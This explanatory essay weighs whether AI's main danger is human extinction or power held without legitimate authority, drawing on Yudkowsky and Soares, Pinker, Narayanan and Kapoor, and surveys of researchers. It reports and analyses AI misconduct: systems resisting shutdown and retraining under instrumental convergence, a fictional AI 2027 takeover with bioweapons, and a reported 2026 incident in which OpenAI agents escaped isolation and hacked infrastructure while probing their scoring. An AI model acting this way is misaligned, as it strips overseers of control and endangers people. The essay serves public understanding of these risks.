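# Is the main danger of advanced AI that it could destroy humanity, or that it is built and controlled without legitimate authority?

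## What is the disagreement about?

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what matters most. Some hold the *outcome view*, which gives priority to the end result, above all whether humanity survives. Others hold the *process view*, which is concerned first with who decides about advanced AI, by what right and under what control. Holders of the outcome view usually argue that a sufficiently capable system would probably kill everyone, whoever builds it, so questions of consent come second. Some holders of the process view doubt that argument. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) treats the inevitability of godlike AI as a story that technology leaders tell, in which only they can keep humanity safe from it. Other holders of the process view take the danger seriously and still think that nobody has the right to impose it on everyone else,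 or to use such a system to rule, even if it works.

The two concerns often appear together. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's announcement, lists them as a broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to *AI Safety Newsletter 65* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group. The first condition would be enough for someone who cared only about survival, and the second for someone who cared only about consent. The signatories ask for both, so the statement doesn't show what they would say if only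 one were met.

### The terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The preamble to the 2025 statement, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the AI must outperform all humans on essentially all such tasks. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) adds the ability to act in the physical world. Its example of a narrow precursor is AlphaGo Master, a program for the board game Go that so outclassed Ke Jie, one of the best players in history, that he called it a "God of Go". A superintelligence would have the same kind of margin over humans in virology, contract law, military planning and salesmanship at once. The definition doesn't specify what goals such a system would have or who would own it.

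*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. If a shopkeeper who wants honest profits tells an AI system to raise profits and it defrauds customers, the system is misaligned. If the shopkeeper wanted the fraud, the system is aligned with the shopkeeper, but the customers are still defrauded. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design and help release a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. A system aligned with that user would help. Safeguards can make a particular system refuse, but Nielsen expects others to build versions without them, and he accuses much of the field of confusing control over a superintelligence with safety from it. Alignment is therefore not enough on either view. On the outcome view, it is a large part of what survival requires, while people who hold the process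 view still have to ask whose intentions the system serves.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not extinction, though Nielsen points out that the wars and collapsing infrastructure that followed might kill the survivors. *Existential catastrophe* is a wider term. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts as existential risks both extinction and other events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if eight billion people lived under it. So might a future in which humans survive but no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, either as voters or as dictators. Bales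 calls this *disenfranchisement*. He distinguishes it from extinction but thinks each could lead to the other, because AI systems indifferent to human welfare would have less reason to keep humans alive, and extinction would end human influence.

The wider term, "existential risk", causes a good deal of confusion. Two people can both say they fear it from AI when one means that everyone dies and the other means that people live in comfort but have no say in how they are ruled.

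A decision or a hold on power has *process legitimacy* when it comes about by fair, accountable and accepted procedures. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach has power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays where, but the players consent and the coach uses the power to develop their skills and careers. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. If a stranger took over the gym, barred the doors and ran the same training sessions, the exercises would be as good as before, but the stranger's authority would not be legitimate. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but he mentions one plausible factor, which is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it or without responding to those interests.

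Legitimacy in this sense does not guarantee a good result. An elected parliament can vote for a ruinous war after a long and open debate. A good result does not create legitimacy afterwards either. A general who seizes the state does not gain legitimate authority by building excellent hospitals. Philosophers disagree about what gives democratic procedures their authority, but how a decision was made is distinct from how it turned out, whichever account is right.

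### Four cases

Since a process can be legitimate or not, and humanity can survive or not, there are four combinations.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate process** | Accountable governments approve the project after open debate and keep the power to stop it. The system works. | The same governments follow the same procedure. Their engineers make an honest mistake, and everyone dies. |
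| **Illegitimate process** | A company builds the system in secret and uses it to overrule every government. People live long and comfortable lives, and nobody can remove the company's directors. | The same company loses control of its system, and everyone dies. |

Both views rank survival under legitimate authority as the best case and extinction without legitimate authority as the worst. They disagree about the two cases in between. On the outcome view, survival under illegitimate rule is far better than extinction from a legitimately taken risk, because survivors can hope to change their rulers and are still alive if they can't. On the strongest version of the process view, the wrong of being ruled forever by an unaccountable power is worse than the disaster of extinction from a risk people freely took.

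Few people would put it so starkly, but even a milder process view can recommend different actions, because people choose between courses of action that each carry some chance of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open international project would carry a 20% chance of extinction and a secret private one 10%, and that the secret one, if it succeeded, would leave its owners in charge of everyone. Give legitimate survival a value of 1, extinction under either project a value of 0, and illegitimate survival a value of *v*. The open project is then worth 0.8 and the secret one 0.9 × *v*. Someone who sets *v* at 0.95, because they think being alive is nearly all that counts, should prefer the secret project (0.855 against 0.8). Someone who sets it at 0.7 should prefer the open one (0.8 against 0.63), even though they also think illegitimate survival is much better than extinction.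 The preference switches at a *v* of about 0.89. Anyone who ranks legitimate extinction above illegitimate survival gives *v* a value below zero, and then no difference in risk, however large, would justify the secret project.

In this form, the disagreement is about how much additional risk of extinction is worth accepting for the sake of a legitimate process. Some defenders of the process view would reject that question. They may say that if people have a right not to live under a power they never authorised, that right limits what anyone may do to them and should not be weighed against other considerations.

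### Who builds it, and what it then does

The table treats "legitimate process" as a single thing, and for many people the obvious example is a democratic process. But "democratic" can describe several different parts of an AI project. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, a speaker called for democratic, multinational development of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, responded with two scenarios, which he recounts in *Applause Lights* (2007). In the first, a group of democratic republics forms a consortium to build AI, and after the usual politicking some interest groups gain unusual influence while others lose out. In the second, rebels build an AI in a basement and instruct it to poll everyone in the world, dropping telephones to people who have none, and to do whatever the majority says. Yudkowsky asked which was more "democratic",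 and whether the speaker would feel safe with either.

The consortium's members answer to voters, at least as much as governments ordinarily do, but the scenario doesn't specify what their finished system will do or for whom. The rebels have no mandate, yet their system follows the wishes of more people than any parliament has ever consulted. Someone who thinks legitimacy depends on who has the right to build the system will favour the consortium, while someone who thinks it depends on how the system behaves may favour the rebels. The second person would first need to settle, for example, who words the questions, what protects a minority that loses every poll, and whether the majority could vote to switch the system off.

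Yudkowsky's question about safety is also separate, because neither a mandate from twenty parliaments nor an instruction to obey a poll makes a system do what its builders intend.

Yudkowsky complained that the speaker, Cascio, had no mechanism in mind. He argued that democracy is a particular way of settling conflicts between groups that want different policies, and that calling for a "democratic" solution without naming such a way works like the sign that prompts a studio audience to clap. The essay reports the conversation somewhat unfairly. In the comments under the original post on the forum LessWrong, Cascio objected that it left out half of his answers. He said he had called both scenarios caricatures and had seen important benefits in the consortium's messy process. He had also admitted that he did not know how interest groups would resolve their conflicts, but had added that the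 problem was unsolved and needed work. Yudkowsky conceded that the recording did not match his memory in every detail. His conceptual point still holds, since Cascio agreed that the mechanism was missing.

People still disagree about what democratic control of AI would mean. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once worked with a non-profit to gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles that govern Claude's behaviour. In Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Garrison Lovely objects that such exercises ask the public how to adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. He argues that a legitimate process for a technology this consequential would start with the decision to build it. Townhall's opinion article *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) argues nearly the opposite. It claims that a society that voted on every invention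 would stop inventing, and that the free market already gives people a form of democratic control because companies have to find out what customers want, a standard by which AI is already democratic. Lovely would presumably reply that people who decline to buy a product still have to live in the world it produces.

### Four meanings of "main risk"

Like "democratic", "main risk" is ambiguous. It can mean the most likely bad outcome, the worst one, the earliest one, or the one where further effort would do the most good.

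The most likely harm from AI may not be the worst one. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Someone who accepts that figure thinks survival is much more likely than extinction, and can consistently expect some abuse of power to be the more likely harm. The same person can also consider extinction the main risk because nothing else would be as bad. The figure is one scientist's judgement rather than a measurement, but the same reasoning applies to any figure under 50%.

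The two dangers also differ in timing. A handful of companies already make the decisions about the most capable AI systems. In an exchange quoted by Townhall, the CBS interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Amodei answered "No one". That complaint concerns the present, whereas extinction by superintelligence would require a system that does not yet exist. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, covers harms on both timescales. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it classes effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks, notes early signs of falling demand for entry-level staff in creative professions, and finds that a risk of losing control of AI systems remains. Earlier harms have a claim on attention because less time remains to prevent them, though this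 does not make them the most important.

Where further effort would do most good is a separate question, because it also depends on what other people are already doing. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would put enough destructive power within reach to cause mass death, up to and including extinction, yet he recommends work on governance and defence outside the companies rather than on alignment. He argues that companies already pay for alignment because well-behaved products sell. Training on human ratings of its answers made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and its success helped to set off the race that worries him. In his account, the market does not pay for governance and defence outside the companies, so an additional person nearly always does more good there. A defender of alignment research can answer that better institutions only delay the danger, and that a reliably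 aligned superintelligence might offer lasting protection. The two sides disagree about the best use of the next researcher or the next million dollars, but they may rank the dangers themselves identically.

Two people can seem to disagree about the main risk from AI when they only mean different things by "main". For example, one might say it is extinction and the other rule by an unaccountable few, even though both put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of unaccountable rule at 40%, and both think extinction much worse. The first is ranking the risks by severity and the second by likelihood. Two people can also agree that extinction is the main risk when one believes it nearly certain and the other gives it one chance in a hundred but considers it bad enough to outweigh everything else. They may well disagree about whether to accept an emergency dictatorship that would halve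 the risk of extinction.

Some disputes will remain even after people agree on what "main danger" means. If it means the most likely danger, or the soonest, the answer depends on facts about technology and politics that nobody yet knows well. If it means the worst outcome, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether it would be worse for humanity to be destroyed by AI built and controlled with legitimate authority or to survive under AI that lacks it.

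### Why the question became pressing in 2026

ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) that warnings from inside the industry that September had revived the old debate over whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. Two months later Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof has not yet been verified. Members of Congress renewed their calls for a halt. The same month, AI executives quarrelled publicly over whether humans should eventually hand important decisions to AI systems. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei denied ever favouring the idea. Mills (2026) observed in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering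 human agency* that the argument was no longer only about how to stop rogue machines from destroying humanity. Few of those involved had a worked-out answer to who should decide. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz accused the industry's leaders of "mumbling applause light terms" about doing something democratic. Yudkowsky had made much the same charge in his 2007 essay.

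## Why might superintelligence kill everyone, whoever builds it?

The best-known defence of the outcome view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, sets out their reasoning in a review that shares the book's title. He takes the argument seriously but is less certain of it than they are.

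Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligence would kill everyone, but not when it will arrive, which technique will produce it or exactly how it would kill people. They call those details "hard calls", because small changes in circumstances could change the answer. They claim that the outcome is an "easy call", because they expect it by whatever route. Similarly, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict every move it will play. A critic who finds one particular story of extinction far-fetched therefore hasn't refuted their argument, which depends on all four of its general premises, about goals, resources, power and second chances.

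### From training to extinction

The argument begins with how AI systems get their goals. Programmers write ordinary software line by line. The makers of a large AI model instead adjust trillions of numbers until the model does well on its training tasks. They can push it in a general direction, such as being helpful to users, but they cannot specify a goal precisely or ensure that the model will keep to it in circumstances that never arose in training, such as being strong enough to overpower them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and from this someone might have predicted that humans would like fat and sugar. Hardly anyone would have predicted that humans would like them frozen, as ice cream. By the same reasoning, an AI system's goals will resemble what its makers rewarded but differ from it in ways nobody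 foresaw.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because AI companies test and retrain their models, whereas evolution had no engineers to correct an unwanted taste. But companies can correct only the faults that their tests reveal. An older problem is that people often fail to say what they really want, so a system that followed its instructions exactly could still ruin whoever gave them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat.

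The premise about goals is what makes the builder's identity irrelevant. Elon Musk once proposed an AI that would seek the truth above all, on the theory that it would find humans too interesting to destroy. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI, idealistic or not", as Adler quotes them. Their answer applies to any purpose a builder might have. A parliament might vote, after a full debate, for a system that respects human rights, and a dictator might order one that obeys him. If training cannot instill either goal, both will get a system with goals that nobody chose, and the parliament's mandate will not make its citizens any safer.

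Yudkowsky and Soares's claim covers anyone who builds superintelligence with roughly the present level of understanding, whatever their intentions. It would not cover a builder who waited until the science was ready. They think humanity could learn to align superintelligence, given enough trial and error, and they want people to build it one day.

The argument that most unintended goals would be harmful relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea, developed by Nick Bostrom, that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving cognitive ability and protecting the final goal from change. Suppose a system's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It can prove none after a shutdown, it can prove more with extra computers, and it will prove fewer if its makers retrain it to write poetry. The system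 therefore has reasons to resist shutdown, gather hardware and prevent retraining, although nobody gave it any of those aims.

Humans are an obstacle to such a system because they use resources it needs and might train a rival superintelligence. It could kill them without hating them. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport reports that Yudkowsky compares this to people building a skyscraper on the site of an ant heap when they have nothing against the ants.

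This reasoning is strongest for goals that call for ever more of something. A system that had to prove a single theorem and then stop would gain much less from seizing a power station, though it might still use extra computers to check its proof. A system that cared about human welfare in the right way would have a reason to protect people.

The third premise is that the system would win a conflict. In the version of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, an AI that can improve its own intelligence becomes better at making further improvements, and so quickly pulls far ahead of humans. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. The resulting system would outdo humans at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in complex systems, and it could anticipate attempts to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on this route, since they leave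 open how superintelligence will come about.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one way humans might lose. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes its ending with disbelief in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In that passage, a superintelligent system waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, and presides over cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In 2030 it finds humans too much of an impediment. It silently spreads biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. The details are fiction, and Yudkowsky and Soares would class them as hard to predict.

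The last premise is that there is no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it. Adler compares the task to landing on Mars. The Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, apparently crashed because its designers had not perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet, but people can find the money to build another lander. Nuclear engineers know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

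Adler argues that if the plan is to detect early signs of failure and switch the system off before it can escape, the detection has to work on its first real trial. He is torn, because extra layers of protection should help somewhat, but he would not want to rely on them when the stakes are so high. His hesitation seems right. Several unreliable safeguards can together make failure much less likely if they fail independently, but a superintelligence might defeat them all by the same means.

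### When does the builder matter?

The premises combine into a simple formula:

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction if built)

The first factor is the chance that anyone builds superintelligence, and the second is the chance that everyone dies if someone does. People can lower the total risk by preventing construction or by ensuring that a more careful builder does it. Which helps more depends on how much a builder's care reduces the second factor. In the two invented cases below, a reckless builder is certain to build superintelligence unless someone intervenes.

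| | Extinction risk with a reckless builder | Extinction risk with a careful builder | Saved by changing the builder | Saved by halving the chance of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is nearly hopeless | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 47.5 points |
| Alignment works if done carefully | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 25 points |

Replacing a reckless builder with a careful one reduces the risk of extinction more than halving the chance that superintelligence is built does, but only if the careful builder's risk is less than half the reckless builder's. This comparison assumes that both changes are equally feasible, which they may not be.

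Suppose the risk of killing everyone is 95% with a reckless builder and 60% with a careful one. Alignment is then very hard, since even the careful builder probably fails, but choosing that builder still lowers the risk by 35 percentage points. "Everyone will probably die" is true in this case, but adding "whoever builds it" is misleading because it suggests that the choice of builder hardly matters. The full claim is right only if alignment is so hard that care barely reduces the risk.

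Someone who doubts that alignment is hopeless may still have reason to prevent construction. If they can't tell which row of the table describes the world, but give the hopeless case a probability above 32%, halving the chance of building saves more on average than changing the builder. At even odds, it saves about 36 points, compared with 25 for changing the builder.

The formula covers only one builder, but "anyone" could include several. If five careful builders each ran an independent 5% risk of causing human extinction, the chance that at least one of them would cause it would be about 23%. A careful builder would then protect humanity only if its success prevented the others from failing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask for a treaty among governments instead of restraint by one company.

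Their argument also concerns only the dangers that come from a system's own goals. Swoboda and colleagues separate these from accidents and misuse, such as a small group making a pathogen with an AI system's help. In one demonstration they cite, researchers repurposed an AI designed to find medicines, and it generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. The danger from misuse depends heavily on the intentions of the people in charge and on how many people have access.

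### What present systems show

Nobody has a superintelligence to test. Researchers can only examine weaker systems, to see whether some of the premises already hold for them.

In the most discussed case, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped an environment meant to isolate them from one another. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that they coordinated in ways OpenAI had not anticipated. They hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated and judged in an August report that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation would score them, more than to steal the answers.

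That finding gives some support to the premise about goals. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, and the training meant to make them useful did not prevent it. The agents also gained access to computers as a means to something else, which is the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. But an interest in a scoring system is very different from an interest in power over humanity. The incident shows that a limited aim can lead to serious trespass, but not that the agents had lasting goals beyond the evaluation.

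Dossier's *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist*, a combative newsletter article, blames such escapes on badly configured test environments that gave AI systems access to the internet. On this reading, engineers should examine a system's access and ignore its goals. Better security would stop many escapes, but bad configuration explains only how agents get out, not why they use an opening in ways their developers would forbid. For present-day agents, this gap matters little in practice, because restricting access solves much of the problem whatever the cause. It would matter much more if future systems could find openings that no human engineer would notice.

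Some researchers find the evidence from alignment work encouraging. In segyges's *against doom and pause ai*, a collection of such arguments, one researcher calls the alignment of current agents based on language models "fairly straightforward" and sees a good chance that ordinary research will solve it within ten years, but adds that systems which keep learning or improve themselves will need constant adjustment. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, also believes that technical work is going better than expected, though he puts the chance of doom at 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. If these researchers are right about present systems, makers have some influence over their systems' goals, and a careful maker should do better than a careless one. The dispute is over whether that influence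 would survive a jump to superintelligence.

Developers' own risk ratings bear on a different premise, the one about winning. Adler noted in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently rated their systems at new levels of risk, and that these systems were still not superintelligent. Singal reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI held back its latest model over safety concerns. The ratings mainly grade what a system could help someone do, such as make weapons. A high rating is evidence of dangerous abilities, so it makes that premise somewhat more plausible. It is only weak evidence about whether a system would use those abilities on its own initiative.

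The gap between "before" and "after" limits all such evidence. A weak system that behaves well may have the goals its makers intended, or it may have other goals and no opportunity to act on them. In the *AI 2027* story, everyone relaxes because the system has behaved well for years. A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning protects the theory from refutation, since bad behaviour counts in its favour and good behaviour barely counts against it. The objection would be much weaker if researchers could say in advance what would change their minds. For example, if they could read a system's goals from its internal workings and use them to correctly predict what it does in situations unlike any in its training, that would be direct evidence against the claim that makers cannot know or choose what they are building.

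### The sceptics' case

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that formal debates reward clever retorts over truth, but repeated his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips.

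Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. But he disputes the argument's steps from capable AI to extinction.

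Pinker objects that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. An essay in the magazine Persuasion goes further and argues that intelligence, like beauty, is a matter of judgement that nobody can measure. Its author points out that a program can pass the bar exam, which largely tests recall, without being fit to practise law.

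Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He recalls that in 2022 critics emphasized that earlier models had failed to add one trophy to two. He predicted that larger models would succeed and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 did. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a given benchmark. Finally, he cites a spoof paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

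Alexander is right about much of this. AI systems' abilities have tended to rise together, and predictions that they would not have often been wrong. But he does not refute Pinker's point about experiments. A system might reason far better than any virologist and still have to wait for cells to grow in a dish. Whether that delay would protect anyone depends on how much a superintelligence could work out from what humans have already published, and how quickly it could run its own experiments.

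The Persuasion essayist adds that runaway self-improvement is impossible, because nearly every real process settles into an equilibrium. Alexander agrees that progress will eventually level off, but sees no reason to think it will do so at or just below the human level. The essayist's claim doesn't provide one, since a plateau far above human ability would also be an equilibrium.

Another objection is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Pinker raises it against the paperclip scenario, IT之家 reports, and the Persuasion essayist denies that AI systems will develop goals independently of human direction. *Consciousness Still Matters*, in The Hinternet, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares brush aside the question of whether AI really wants anything. When asked whether the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win, they answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." Yet much of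 their argument, the essay says, makes sense only if AI does want things.

This objection is partly wrong, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a desire for power. Stockfish defends its queen without one. The stronger objection is that Stockfish pursues goals only within a chess game, while the extinction argument needs a system that steers events across the whole world, over long periods, towards an outcome its makers did not choose. The July incident makes it harder to insist that AI agents always stay within the bounds of their task, but one breach in pursuit of a score is weak evidence for aims that broad.

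The premise about winning is the least developed of the four. Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, who are more intelligent, and suggested that the fate of humans might depend on machines in the same way. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison depicts helplessness without explaining it. Someone who uses it should say what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resist. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Adler quotes, expects that an AI system will at some point copy itself out of a laboratory, spread across the internet and do a lot of damage. He doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he doubts that greater intelligence makes that much difference.

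Adler responds by asking such doubters how they can be sure. That is a fair question about a risk this large, but it shifts the burden of proof and does not defend the premise. Extinction also requires more than a takeover. A system could defeat every army and take over every government while leaving millions of people alive, and it would then need a further reason to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares point to competition for resources and fear of a rival, but a system that had already won would have less to fear from the survivors. An AI takeover that ends human control but leaves people alive is therefore easier to reach than the extinction predicted in the book's title.

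Other critics object to the number of steps in the argument. In remarks in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker described the reasoning as "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Chilson says in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, but that the book offers a chain of thought experiments.

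Long arguments lose certainty at every step. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 41% chance. This seriously weakens the claim that everyone *will* die, but it does less to show that the danger is negligible. To bring the conclusion down to 1%, a critic would have to give each premise only about a 32% chance. Adler thinks that even a 1–2% chance of killing everyone is far too high to tolerate if anything can be done about it.

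### What experts estimate

In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from 2024, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander cites the result as evidence against the suspicion that companies invented the danger for their own benefit, and guesses that the figures would be higher now.

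An older survey by the same group is now mainly of historical interest. Of the 2,778 researchers it covered, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as serious as human extinction (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*).

The 2024 survey question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. The answers therefore show widespread concern among researchers about these outcomes, but not how many fear extinction in particular.

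Individual estimates of extinction risk made the news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another researcher there, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called that "not unreasonable". Pinker notes that Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction have ranged from one in five to one in three.

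None of these numbers comes from an established method. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares them to a late-night student argument, in which people assign probabilities to things they have no framework for estimating. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, adds that most insiders who predict doom know little about the fields they expect it to come from. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he does not dismiss the warning. Expertise in training AI models helps in judging whether developers can control a system's goals, but it helps much less in judging whether a pathogen could kill everyone.

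Even as rough judgements, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone will die whoever builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly certain to be built and puts the chance of extinction at 20% must also think that, if built, it has about a 20% chance of causing extinction. That is far below the 90% or more of the hopeless case. But we can't tell from the 20% alone whether they think the builder matters. One person might say 20% because they expect reckless builders to fail often and careful ones hardly ever. Another might think there is a 20% chance that alignment is hopeless for everybody and an 80% chance that it is easy for everybody, so the choice of builder makes no difference. To tell these two people apart, a survey would have to ask each for two figures, one for a careful builder and one for a reckless one.

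## Why do others say the main problem is who decides?

Two kinds of people hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction and still say that the main problem is who decides. Doubters think superintelligence is unlikely to kill everyone, and many of them add that warnings about extinction strengthen the companies that issue them. Objectors think it might well kill everyone, and protest that a handful of people are taking that risk for the whole species. The two groups can sound alike, but a proof that superintelligence was harmless would vindicate the doubters and remove part of the objectors' complaint. It isn't obvious how much of that complaint would be left.

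### The doubters

O'Sullivan points out that the loudest warnings come from people who are racing to build superintelligence, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. A company that claims to protect humanity from its own invention can ask for enormous investment, light regulation and control over the important decisions. It can also say that its rivals would be less careful, which makes hurrying look responsible. And public debate starts to seem optional if extinction is at stake.

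O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the talk of saving humanity gave way to profit as soon as the two conflicted. The episode shows that directors with the formal power to remove their chief executive could not keep him out. It doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe. If the danger is real, the episode is more alarming, because the people whose job was to restrain the company failed.

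*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) proposes an explanation for how a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, could last for years without evidence. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the promised product soon works or disappoints. In what the paper calls *deep hype*, the promised transformation of civilisation is so far in the future that nobody can check it, while money and attention keep coming. Venture capitalists can then describe extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty, themselves as guardians of humanity's future, and elected governments as obstacles.

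This fits promises without a date, but many of the industry's promises have one. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, noted that the builders of the most advanced systems expected AGI within two to five years. The earliest of those dates has now passed, so anyone can compare the forecast with the systems on sale. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who has written more than most about AI and legitimate power, thinks the forecasters were not far off. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, slides he wrote after the Hugging Face incident, he says that anyone shown today's coding agents in 2022 would have called them AGI. O'Sullivan is right that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. Their record is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but a much weaker one to distrust tests of existing systems.

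Other doubters attack the premises rather than the motives. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step of the argument, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The best-known work of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that adoption will take decades wherever mistakes can kill, because hospitals and power companies change slowly and regulators make them show that a change is safe. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people can limit what an AI system is able to affect, however intelligent it is, by familiar means such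 as auditing, monitoring and restricted access.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the urgent questions about AI are who owns it, who profits and who answers for the harm, as with any powerful technology. Lazar agrees that social and human factors will shape AI's effects on society, but finds it "not remotely plausible" to call AI itself a normal technology. The Hugging Face incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, since OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. It doesn't refute their view, because they could answer that the company had neglected the ordinary controls they recommend.

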